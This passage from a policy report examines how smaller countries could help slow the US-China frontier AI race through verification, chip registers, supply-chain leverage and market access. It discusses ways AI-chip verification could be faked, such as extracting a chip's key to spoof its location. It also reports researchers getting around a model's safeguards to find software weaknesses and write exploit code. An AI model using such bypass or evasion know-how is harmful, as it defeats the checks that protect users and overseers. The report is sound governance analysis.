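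New Zealand got what it wanted in its own harbours, but the American navy didn't change its weapons to suit New Zealand. President George H. W. Bush ordered tactical nuclear weapons off all American surface ships in 1991, mainly because of the collapse of Soviet power. The episode is more useful for showing what a small ally may lose by defying the United States. Washington was strict partly to discourage other allies from doing the same, and it might have a similar motive if an ally refused American AI systems.

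### How nuclear inspectors gained their powers

Anews reports that Norway's prime minister, like Stubb, has compared the institution proposed in the September Call to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA gained its powers gradually over about 40 years.

President Eisenhower proposed the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1953, and it began work in 1957. It was meant to spread the benefits of nuclear energy as well as prevent its misuse. At first it inspected only the equipment and material that governments placed under its supervision, often because a supplier such as the United States made inspections a condition of sale. Its first inspection rules, from 1961, covered only small reactors.

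The Non-Proliferation Treaty gave the International Atomic Energy Agency a much larger role, because members without nuclear weapons had to accept checks on all their nuclear material. But inspectors mostly checked what each government had declared, and after the Gulf War of 1991 they discovered that Iraq had hidden a weapons programme. In 1997 the agency's board approved a model agreement that gives inspectors access to more places and lets them take environmental samples. It applies only to countries that accept it. If the board finds that a country has broken its obligations, it can report the country to the UN Security Council, but the agency cannot force the country to comply.

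The five nuclear powers that the treaty recognises don't have to accept these checks, though each has voluntarily opened some of its civilian plants to them. An AI agency that inspected American and Chinese developers would therefore need authority that the IAEA has never had over the leading countries.

### When small states succeed

| Effort | What the smaller states provided | Did the great powers want an agreement? | Cost to the great powers | Result |
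|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irish resolutions | A text both blocs could accept | Yes, by 1961 | Low, since they kept their weapons | A basis for the 1968 treaty |
| Seismic expert group | Shared data and a tested network | Not all of them until the 1990s | Low while it was only research | The monitoring system for the test ban |
| Six-Nation Initiative | Stations and observers | The Soviet Union did; the United States did not | High for the United States, which wanted to test | No agreement |
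| Landmine ban | A deadline and talks without a veto | Only with exceptions, in the American case | Moderate | A treaty without the United States, China or Russia |
| New Zealand's ban | No service; it refused access to its ports | No | Low in one country, higher if others copied it | Nuclear-free ports and a suspended alliance |

Offering a useful technical service helped smaller states, but it wasn't enough. Sweden took part in both the expert group and the Six-Nation Initiative, which used much of the same seismology. But the Six-Nation Initiative asked the United States to stop testing immediately. The expert group asked only for data, and its results were ready when the great powers became more interested in a ban.

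The great powers' existing interests mattered more than the diplomats' skill. Aiken's plan for central Europe failed, but he succeeded a few years later with one that suited both superpowers. Proposals also did better when they required little change from the great powers. Ireland's 1961 resolution left NATO's arrangements alone and passed without opposition, while Sweden's draft challenged them and split the committee.

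These are famous cases, and nobody knows how many similar efforts failed without historians studying them. The conditions also overlap, because a government is more likely to want an agreement that requires it to give up little. Still, the conditions explain the failures as well as the successes, and they suggest that a small country should build its technical service before the great powers ask for it.

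The landmine ban is the main exception, because it succeeded without most of the great powers. But its members could reduce the harm by destroying their own mines, whereas a frontier AI treaty signed only by middle powers would barely affect the most capable models.

### How AI differs

Governments own their nuclear weapons, while companies own most frontier models. A president can order a halt to nuclear tests, but would probably need new legislation, or an agreement with each company, to limit training runs. Private ownership doesn't make an international agreement impossible, though. The IAEA inspects reactors owned by private electricity companies, because governments require the companies to allow it.

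The speed of AI development is a bigger problem. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect 12 years after Aiken's first proposal, and the seismologists worked for 20 years before they had a treaty. At Tarassenko's count of three model generations a year, those periods would equal about 36 and 60 generations of AI. The landmine treaty was signed only 14 months after Axworthy's invitation, or three to four generations. That pace is more suitable, but it was possible partly because the negotiators did not wait for the great powers.

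Nuclear inspectors can also distinguish civilian from military material fairly well. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to less than 5%, while weapons generally need about 90%. No comparable measurement separates civilian from military AI, because a model that helps a company find weaknesses in its own software could also help an army attack someone else's. AI's commercial value also makes restraint more expensive, whereas a country that stopped testing nuclear weapons lost no export sales.

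Models are harder to count, too. A nuclear explosion sends waves through the whole planet, but someone can copy a finished model onto a few hard drives. Training a model is easier to notice than copying one. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that the nuclear comparison works quite well for training, because frontier training needs enormous data centres and involves only five to ten companies. Many steps in the AI supply chain have just one to three companies, while each of the controlled nuclear goods he considers has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. But he assumes that progress will continue to depend on computing power, and admits that his proposals would be much less convincing if better algorithms or training spread over many sites reduced that dependence or made training harder to notice.

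The Non-Proliferation Treaty also suited the countries that were ahead. They promised to negotiate on disarmament, but could keep their weapons while everyone else went without. An agreement to slow frontier AI would restrict the two leading countries themselves, so it is more like the test ban that the United States rejected in 1986. In 1987, the superpowers agreed to give up a whole class of missiles. They sent their own inspectors to each other's sites, and smaller countries took part mainly by hosting some of the missile bases.

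## How could other countries help the United States and China slow the race?

An agreement to slow frontier AI would mainly restrict the United States and China, and each would worry that the other was cheating. Only those two can decide to slow down, but other countries may be able to make that decision less risky. How much other countries can help depends on why the two are racing and on what inspectors could check.

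### Why rivals who fear AI may still race

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes three dangers of a race to build AI that outperforms people. A country could lose the race, the competition could start a war, or people could lose control of the technology. Losing control would harm both countries, whichever of them built the system, while losing the race would harm only the loser. A government that slows down alone reduces the shared danger only a little, because its rival is still building, but it takes on the whole risk of falling behind. Both governments can therefore keep racing even if they believe that losing control would be the worst outcome.

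The table below gives each outcome an invented score from 0 to 10. The American score comes first.

| | China slows | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States slows** | 7, 7 | 1, 9 |
| **United States races** | 9, 1 | 3, 3 |

If China slows, the United States scores 9 by racing and 7 by slowing. If China races, the United States scores 3 by racing and 1 by slowing. Racing is better for the United States either way, and the same is true for China, so both race and score 3 when they could have scored 7 by both slowing. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to slow doesn't solve it, because each side would do best by breaking the promise.

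Now suppose both governments conclude that a country racing alone might well lose control of what it builds. The score for racing alone falls from 9 to 6, and the other scores stay the same. Each government now does best by slowing if the other slows and racing if the other races, so it has to judge how likely the other is to slow.

If that probability is p, slowing is worth 7p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 6p, to the United States, and racing is worth 6p + 3(1 − p), or 3 + 3p. Slowing is better only if p is above two-thirds. The same calculation applies to China, so if both governments would like to slow but each is only 60% sure that the other will, they will still race.

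### How verification and changed payoffs alter the result

Verification can directly raise each side's confidence that the other will comply, since a year of clean inspection reports is a reason to expect another. It also makes cheating less attractive, because if the honest side discovers the cheating early and starts racing again, the cheater loses most of its advantage and the honest side loses less.

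Suppose cheating has a chance d of being discovered, and discovery leads straight to both countries racing and scoring 3. In the version where racing alone is worth 6, the cheat's expected score is then 6 − 3d and the honest country's is 1 + 2d. Slowing is the better choice if p is above (2 − 2d)/(3 + d). The next table also applies this assumption to the original prisoner's dilemma.

| Chance of discovering a cheat | Confidence needed if racing alone is worth 9 | Confidence needed if racing alone is worth 6 |
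|---|---|---|
| None | No level is enough | 67% |
| 50% | 50% | 29% |
| 80% | 13% | 11% |

Imperfect inspections can still be useful. In the prisoner's dilemma, slowing becomes a reasonable choice for a sufficiently confident government once the chance of discovery exceeds one in three.

Changing the payoffs can have a similar effect. If racing alone is worth 6, an agreement that a country left behind will still get access to the other's medical and scientific advances might raise the value of slowing alone from 1 to 2. Each country would then need to be 50% confident that the other will slow, down from 67%, without any inspections.

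These results rest on optimistic assumptions about timing. If inspectors take a year to discover cheating, the cheater may keep a year's lead, and a false alarm could end an agreement that both sides were keeping. But the calculation does show that it would be valuable for other countries to give each side early, credible evidence about what the other is doing.

Such evidence might be useful even without an agreement. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, Americans may be underestimating p. But China could still want to catch up with today's frontier models. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the former American security official Chris McGuire describes China as close enough to believe that it can.

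### What if each side can choose how careful to be?

Real developers have more than two options, because they can take more or fewer precautions. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled this choice in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, each team receives a random level of capability and picks a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI doesn't cause a disaster. If there is a disaster, every team gets 0. Otherwise, the winner gets 1 and each other team gets 1 − e, where e measures how hostile the teams are to each other.

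Suppose two teams know each other's capability and the leader is 0.3 ahead. If e is 1, the follower dislikes a rival's victory as much as a disaster and will drop almost all its precautions to win. The leader can then maintain a safety level of only 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. If e is 0.5, the follower gains less from a reckless victory, so the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.3/0.5, or 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40%.

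The main finding is that more teams, or more hostility between them, can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. Surprisingly, the danger also grows when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities, because a team that learns a rival is close behind will cut safety to stay ahead.

This suggests that a third country should be careful about which facts it passes on. Confirmation that China is keeping to a limit would encourage American restraint, but news that a Chinese laboratory has almost caught up could discourage it. The model is more useful for identifying what makes a race worse than for judging how dangerous the present one is, because it assumes that the first team to succeed takes everything, that every precaution slows a team down, and that the teams can't make and verify an agreement.

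### What could inspectors check?

The usual proposal is to limit the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. Inspectors would have to find the AI chips and confirm that nobody was using them for a run above the limit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) assesses ways to do both. The readiness estimates below come from that paper and date from November 2024.

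| Method | How it works | Readiness | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site inspections | Inspectors count chips and install cameras | Could start immediately | Governments must let them in, and they may miss undeclared sites |
| Location signals | A chip answers distant servers, and the delay shows roughly where it is | Needs chips that resist tampering | Anyone who extracts a chip's secret key can fake its location |
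| Checked records | The operator logs what its chips did, and inspectors re-run a sample | Needs a data centre that all sides trust | The re-run work may contain trade or military secrets |
| Connection limits | Groups of chips can answer users but can't exchange enough data to train together | Minor changes to existing technology | Inspectors need continuing physical access |
| Secure processors | A sealed component compares a chip's memory with the work its owner declared | Less than two years to design and test one version | The seal must withstand a government that has the chip in its hands |
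| Interviews and whistleblowers | Staff tell inspectors what their employer is doing | Strong precedents | Staff may fear punishment |

Connection limits are promising because training a model requires moving far more data between chips than ordinary use does. Chips training a model together must constantly exchange updates to its parameters, while a chip answering a question sends out only a little text. Inspectors could let 128 chips communicate quickly with one another but give the group a very slow link to everything else. The operator could still sell the model's answers, and the inspectors would never need to read its code.

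Governments might also want to test each other's models. Each would have to be sure that the model it tested was the one in use, and neither would want to reveal its secrets. Some chips have a protected area that runs only code both sides have approved. Scher and Thiergart expected basic versions soon, but doubted that existing chips could keep out a determined government.

They concluded that governments could probably verify many agreements even at short notice, if they allowed enough physical access. Most of the more discreet methods needed years of research. Two years later, some may be further along, and one version of the secure processor could in principle exist by now if someone had funded it then.

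Finding existing chips may be the hardest part. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) considers new chips much easier to track, since a few factories make nearly all the advanced ones, while smuggled chips may have no formal records. Epoch AI's lowest estimate is that 290,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Running together at full speed, they could in theory complete 10²⁶ operations in about four days. In practice they probably belong to many owners in many places, but a limit on training would do little if inspectors didn't know where that many chips were.

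### What the draft agreement would do

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that believes superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) sets out a draft agreement that would stop progress towards superintelligence for as long as safety research needs, potentially for decades.

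The draft would forbid any new training run above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. People could keep using existing models. The upper limit is a tenth of the level at which the EU imposes extra duties, and it is below the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025.

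Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside a monitored site. That many chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, and even at full speed they would take around two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. Governments would also restrict research into better training methods, because otherwise developers could build more dangerous models without using more computing power.

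An Executive Council would run the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. The council could admit other states with significant power or particular leverage over AI development. Scher and colleagues want to keep the council small so that few governments have to agree to change a threshold. A country that controls a necessary step in chipmaking would have a strong claim to a seat, unlike Ireland or New Zealand.

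Other countries would use their police and intelligence agencies to help locate chips, let monitors into their data centres, and control exports of chips and chipmaking equipment. In return, they could get security and access to computing for permitted uses. Countries that refused could face sanctions, and as a last resort the coalition would disrupt a project to build superintelligence. The United States and China would also carry out their own checks, so they wouldn't have to rely on anyone else's inspectors.

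Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for this does not exist, and that the United States would give up its lead. Two countries worried only about AI-enabled cyberattacks would be very unlikely to agree to stop nearly all frontier training. But they could use parts of the draft, such as the chip registers and monitored sites, for a much looser limit. Barnett notes that slowing AI down requires largely the same monitoring as stopping it.

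### What opened up in 2026

Employees of AI companies called for slower development of frontier AI in a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, and on 12 September Anthropic's Dario Amodei made his own proposal in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he wanted independent evaluators to work inside AI companies, companies to coordinate the pace of progress, and countries to cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to having the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

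A company can admit evaluators on its own, but coordination requires its rivals to agree, and American competition law may make it difficult even for willing companies. The industry is also divided. Rendall and colleagues report that in August Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, stressed the importance of speeding up American innovation and slowing the country's rivals. Staff who favour a slower pace could help by giving interviews or acting as whistleblowers, which are among the few checks that would work immediately. But these checks depend on employees in China being equally free to speak, which is doubtful.

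Later in September, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which gave the dialogue different names. The White House called it a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using Trump's preferred name for AI, while China's State Council called it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. More importantly, InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) reported that the two governments had not said when the channel would start, which incidents would trigger a message, or what a message would contain.

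On 10 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would be real progress because it concerns the models themselves and not just their accidents.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, reports in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) that Xi called for more coordination on safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. Bessent said afterwards that both leaders wanted a person involved in any major military operation, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree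 on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included this, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* found no public explanation of how anyone would monitor it. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi agreed that people should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published that agreement. The new understanding covers more military decisions but is much less firm.

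It is unclear whether the dialogue held its planned November session. A fourth meeting between Trump and Xi was due in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

None of this slows frontier development. Bessent told CNBC that the military understanding had nothing to do with competition, and that American laboratories should keep their lead. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Three days before he met Xi, his Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in data centres abroad, and China threatened countermeasures, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. McGuire thinks September's results may already have been close to the most the two countries could agree on.

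Both governments still seem to treat racing alone as a prize, as in the first table. But they have agreed to tell each other when something goes badly wrong, and a working channel for doing so would give them some practice in sharing uncomfortable facts about AI.

### What could a third country offer?

A private channel is the least urgent service at the moment. Trump and Xi met three times between May and November, and their treasury and trade officials talk regularly. But such contacts can stop suddenly. In August 2022 China suspended several military talks with the United States because Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, had visited Taiwan, and more than a year passed before Joe Biden and Xi agreed to resume them. A government that both sides trusted could carry messages during a break like that. Pakistan carried messages between the two countries before Richard Nixon's opening to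 China, and Henry Kissinger flew to Beijing from there in 1971. The go-between has to be on good terms with both governments before the break.

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI on neutral ground, in Geneva in May 2024. The two countries' leaders have since been willing to visit each other, so they don't need a neutral venue to start talking. A neutral country could help more by hosting the data centre where inspectors re-run samples of each side's work, because neither power would want to send sensitive code to the other's territory. Both might still fear that the host would leak the code or that the rival would break in, so the host would need excellent security. The United States would also have to let it buy the chips.

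Other countries could also supply inspectors. A Chinese laboratory that would never admit an American engineer might let a Swiss or Singaporean one count its chips. But the United States may not accept a Swiss report that China is complying, particularly if American intelligence agencies disagree. The United States and the Soviet Union relied on their own inspectors under their 1987 missile treaty. Joint teams might satisfy both governments, with neutral engineers handling the most sensitive equipment while American and Chinese observers check their methods.

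Inspectors will also need access to chips outside the United States and China, and host governments can start helping without permission from either country. ByteDance rents chips in Malaysia, and the Emirati campus will have American partners. Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates could record which chips are in those data centers and who uses them. They may hesitate because customers who dislike inspections can rent elsewhere.

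In the near term, other countries can probably contribute most by helping to develop technical standards. Two governments that agree to limit training could still disagree about what counts toward the limit. They would need to decide, for instance, whether a company that improves an old model is starting a new training run, and whether to count the computing that one model uses to produce training data for another. The international network of safety institutes has experience settling similar questions for model tests. The United States belongs to the network but China doesn't, so Chinese officials may treat its standards as American. If Bessent's exchange of testing practices goes ahead, the network's members could use it to compare methods with their Chinese counterparts. The United States and China could also write standards by themselves, but they would then have to design and test everything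 while negotiating.

Middle powers could also pay for verification research that takes longer. Scher and Thiergart think that good verification could make an agreement more likely, and they list secure processors, trusted data centres and inference-only chips among the projects that researchers need to start early. A prototype would cost far less than a frontier model. As with the seismologists' network in the 1980s, others could begin before the two leading powers agreed to anything.

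The requirements for incident reports are clearer because the channel already exists on paper. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst quoted by VOA, says both governments would first need laws or rules requiring their own companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on a threshold, and might need permanent technical staff. He thinks an AI agent breaking into a website in the other country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

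Suppose an American AI agent got into a government portal in Shanghai. The United States would say it was an accident, and China would have good reason to wonder whether that was true. Australia could help by sharing records of how a similar agent got into its Medicare portal with no hostile government behind it. Those records would be more convincing than an American denial because they would come from a country that had been a victim itself. A shared archive of such cases would let the United States and China compare a new incident with earlier ones within hours.

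Most of the Anglosphere is at a disadvantage here. Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand share intelligence with the United States through the Five Eyes alliance, so China may suspect that they would slant a report to protect an American company or pass on whatever China told them. Ireland isn't a member and is militarily neutral, but depends heavily on American technology companies. Reports might be more believable if they came from a group that included Singapore or Brazil and published the technical evidence. Triolo expects the channel's survival to depend on how well it protects sensitive information, so some evidence would have to stay private.

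### Do only Washington and Beijing matter?

There is a strong case that only the United States and China can decide whether the race slows. They have most of the world's AI computing power, and no other country is close to the frontier. Scher and colleagues expect that if the two led a coalition, nearly all other states would join, some of them reluctantly. On this view, British or Canadian diplomats could spend years on a draft agreement and have no effect until the American and Chinese presidents changed their minds, and might not be needed after that.

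According to the same paper, a bargain between the United States and China would not be enough. It estimates that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a joint pause without worldwide enforcement would probably last a couple of years before the next developer caught up.

Barnett argues that waiting makes this harder. Chips are spreading to more places, and governments that expect restrictions may stockpile them or keep some in military sites that they won't open to foreigners. Training methods are also improving, so a given ability takes less computing each year, by a factor of 3 to 60 depending on the estimate. An ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁴ in about four years at the slowest of these rates, or just over one year at the fastest. Dozens of countries might then have the chips for it.

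A dangerous model is much harder to control once it exists. Barnett writes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips but running it may take only a few, and that the largest open models fit into about a terabyte, the size of an ordinary laptop's drive. So a country could never prove that it had deleted every copy.

If more countries built frontier AI, more governments would also have to agree to slow down. If each government had an 80% chance of accepting a particular text, independently of the others, two would both accept it 64% of the time, and five would all accept it 33% of the time. This exaggerates the difficulty, because governments influence each other and small ones might well follow the United States and China. But a government that had just spent tens of billions of euros on a national frontier developer would be much less likely to follow. Macron's proposal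 for several countries to pool their computing power could make Europe safer from American pressure, but it could also make a later agreement harder to reach.

So the American and Chinese governments will decide whether a slowdown begins, but other countries have more say over whether it could last, and they can start preparing before those governments are ready. France, the United Arab Emirates and others with large data centers under construction could register every advanced chip as it arrives, when chips are easy to count and none have been hidden. They could also design the buildings so that inspectors can check how the chips are connected. Barnett recommends preserving such options now because they cost relatively little. A register would be useful even without an agreement, because a government that knows where its chips are can more easily find out who is using them for cyberattacks.

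## Could other countries slow frontier AI by withholding chip supplies or market access?

Chip registers and neutral inspectors are useful only if the United States and China want to slow down. A few countries could try to slow them anyway, because American developers rely on foreign suppliers for their chips and on foreign customers for part of their revenue. If these countries were determined to cut chip supplies, they would probably hold back the growth of computing capacity for several years. But developers could go on training models with the chips they already have, and the United States could retaliate severely against the countries responsible.

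### Where an AI chip comes from

An AI chip begins as a design, usually by an American company such as Nvidia. A factory prints the design onto silicon by lithography, which projects a pattern of light onto a wafer with a light-sensitive coating. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, sells machines that can print with it. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machines work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. Zeiss makes the mirrors in Germany, and they are so smooth that if one were as big as Germany, its tallest bump would be about a tenth of a millimetre high.

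Japanese companies make most of the photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used in chipmaking, and Tokyo Electron builds most of the machines that apply it. Ajinomoto, another Japanese company, makes nearly all the insulating film in the packages that hold advanced processors. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea make most of the high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data. TSMC in Taiwan makes the processors and joins them to the memory.

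The shares below are approximate figures for 2025. The replacement times are rough estimates of how long the United States would need to replace a foreign supplier that stopped supplying it completely.

| Step | Main supplier | Share | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% | About ten years |
| Mirrors for those machines | Zeiss (Germany) | 100% | About ten years |
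| EUV photoresist | Several Japanese companies | 90% | Two to four years |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea) | 80% | Two to four years |
| Manufacture of the most advanced chips | TSMC (Taiwan) | 90% | Three to five years |

ASML says it spent more than €6 billion over 17 years developing EUV. The United States would start with some of the necessary capability, because ASML builds the light source for its machines in San Diego. China's progress also suggests how long it might take to develop EUV without ASML. The Netherlands has not let ASML sell China an EUV machine since 2019, and by late 2025 Chinese engineers had reportedly built a prototype that had yet to make a working chip. Press estimates for its first chips ranged from 2028 to 2030, nine to eleven years after the Netherlands blocked sales.

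Factories and memory take less time. TSMC announced its first advanced factory in Arizona in May 2020 and reached volume production there in late 2024, even with its existing experience. Samsung, which had made memory for decades, took about a year and a half to get one type of high-bandwidth memory through Nvidia's tests. The third large memory maker, Micron, is American and could expand.

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) concludes that Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay AI programmes, but that the superpowers would probably have domestic supply chains within "a handful of years". That estimate seems about right for memory and chemicals but too short for EUV lithography.

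None of the Anglosphere countries controls a step like these. Britain is home to Arm, whose designs are in many data-centre processors, and Intel has a large factory in Ireland, but Arm's main owner is Japanese and Intel is American. Canada, Australia and New Zealand have even less to withhold, so all five countries would matter mainly as customers. Project Ploughshares (2025), a Canadian peace research organisation, warns that most states depend on the few that make chips and the even fewer that design the tools, and that a country that sides with either power could lose its access.

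### What a cut would stop

How soon a cutoff caused a shortage would depend on what was withheld. If ASML shipped no new machines, factories would keep making chips on the ones they have, and the shortage would appear a year or two later, when new factories lacked machines. If ASML also withdrew its engineers and spare parts, working machines would start to fail much sooner. If TSMC stopped supplying chips, developers would have no new ones once existing stocks ran out.

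Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Suppose American developers have 100 units of capacity, all chip deliveries stop today, and 5% of their chips fail each year.

| | Today | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply continues | 100 | 330 | 1,089 |
| Supply stops | 100 | 95 | 90 |

After a year the developers would have 29% of the capacity they had expected, and after two years 8%, but they could still train frontier models. Half of the chips OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, running at 30% of their peak speed for 90 days, would perform about 2 × 10²⁷ operations, twenty times the threshold in California's law. OpenAI would have to divert some of those chips from serving paying customers.

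Training methods would also keep improving. At Barnett's slowest rate, a threefold gain each year, 95 units next year would do the work of 285 today, compared with 990 if supplies had continued. Measured in doublings, progress would run at slightly less than half its usual speed. The slowdown could be larger, because researchers need chips to test new methods.

The United States has already tried withholding chips, restricting China's supply of advanced ones since October 2022. Chinese developers are still only months behind American developers, though smuggled chips and copying from American models have helped them. The controls have limited how much China can build but have not stopped it from training models, and have given its government a strong reason to pay for a domestic chip industry.

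A smaller dispute between two middle powers ended similarly. In July 2019 Japan tightened its controls on three chipmaking materials, including EUV photoresist, that South Korean factories depended on. The factories kept running. Samsung bought photoresist from a Japanese joint venture in Belgium, and South Korea's government paid local companies to develop substitutes. Japan lifted the measures in 2023, but by then its suppliers had permanently lost some of their Korean business.

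### How Washington could respond

The United States has some control over foreign chipmaking machines because they contain American parts and software. Every EUV machine needs a light source from San Diego, and nearly all chip designers use American software. The 2022 rules against China applied to any American-made chip equipment worldwide (Bradford, Li and Waxman, 2025). These powers used to rest on emergency legislation, but Congress has since written them into a dedicated export-control law, according to *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, by the Washington think tank CSIS.

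Allies have only partly followed US chip export controls. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* calls the 2022 US rules a diplomatic gamble, because Washington consulted its allies but then acted alone. The Netherlands and Japan introduced their own controls in 2023, but according to War on the Rocks, they never matched some American rules, such as the one that stops Americans from working in advanced Chinese chip factories.

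The United States can block ASML's sales by withholding parts, but it can't obtain machines that way. If the Netherlands refused to supply American chipmakers, the United States could stop sending light sources, and ASML would then have no EUV machines to sell to anyone. This would hurt the Dutch severely and stop them from selling to China instead, but American chipmakers would still be short of machines.

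Tariffs are easier for the United States to use. In 2025 Japan promised to invest $550 billion in the United States and South Korea promised $350 billion, largely to get lower tariffs on cars and other exports. Taiwan has since signed a trade agreement that commits it to tighter controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment that might reach China. These governments have shown that they will make large concessions to keep access to the American market.

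The strongest American response may be a threat to withdraw security guarantees. Japan and South Korea host American troops, and the Netherlands and Germany rely on NATO. Taiwan depends on possible American help against a Chinese attack, and its chips are one reason Americans give for defending it. Taiwan could not manage without American protection, although New Zealand has done so since 1986.

### The suspension of June 2026

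The US government can also cut off access to the models themselves, as it did in June 2026. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model: Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards and was for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of organisations that defend computer systems.

Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either version. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both versions for everyone.

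Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify weaknesses in software. In one case it also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) claims that many less capable models could do the same, including a Chinese one. That is the company's own account, and the government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and general access to Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the order. At first, Mythos 5 returned only for a set of American organisations.

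Foreign politicians reacted within days. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, said the restrictions showed the danger of relying too heavily on a few American providers (Fortune, 2026). Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026) describes G7 talks about getting the best models to foreign users through "trusted partners". *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (Shamir, 2026) reports that politicians as far apart politically as Gabriel Attal in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands called for more AI sovereignty.

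The suspension showed that the United States can cut off every foreign user's access to a frontier model within hours, without a new law. Ten days earlier, the president had signed an executive order that ruled out mandatory licensing. In Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), critics say the controls amount to licensing.

The order is much weaker evidence that Washington would use this power to punish an ally, because it treated all foreigners alike and Americans lost access too. But an ally planning to withhold chips now has to assume that its hospitals, banks and software companies could lose access to the best American models the same evening.

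Anthropic and the US government settled the suspension between themselves. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) calls their agreement a fragile truce. The company promised American agencies earlier access to its models and more information about attempts to misuse them. Allies complained and held meetings, but none seems to have threatened to withhold chips or chipmaking machines.

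The embargo also hurt the United States. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, compares the damage to that of 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance sent foreign customers looking for alternatives. Kerry was acting commerce secretary at the time. He counts 46 countries now putting public money into about 135 national AI projects. If some of these succeed, threatening to cut off American models will be less effective, but more developers may also join the race.

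### Three proposals with different aims

Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr propose using market access to make AI safer in an October 2026 article, which PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises. Countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members would admit a model to their combined market only if it had passed pre-release tests and an independent audit. They would also share testing facilities and an incident-monitoring system, and agree on red lines for frontier development, with the Geneva summit as a target.

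A bigger market would make the Brussels effect stronger. In the earlier worked example, the EU accounted for a fifth of the developer's €15 billion profit. If a wider coalition accounted for half, leaving its market would cost the developer €7.5 billion. The developer would also be more willing to sell one safer model everywhere. If a second training run still cost €1 billion, the developer would accept a safeguard worldwide as long as the safeguard cost less than about 13% of its profit outside the coalition, up from 8% when only the EU required it.

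Developers have reason to care about foreign sales. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) points out that the valuations of Anthropic and OpenAI depend on people worldwide adopting their best models. But threatening to withhold market access works better on companies than on the US government, which itself closed those markets to Anthropic for 18 days. Participating countries would also need laws to enforce their conditions for market access, and few countries outside the EU have any binding rules on testing.

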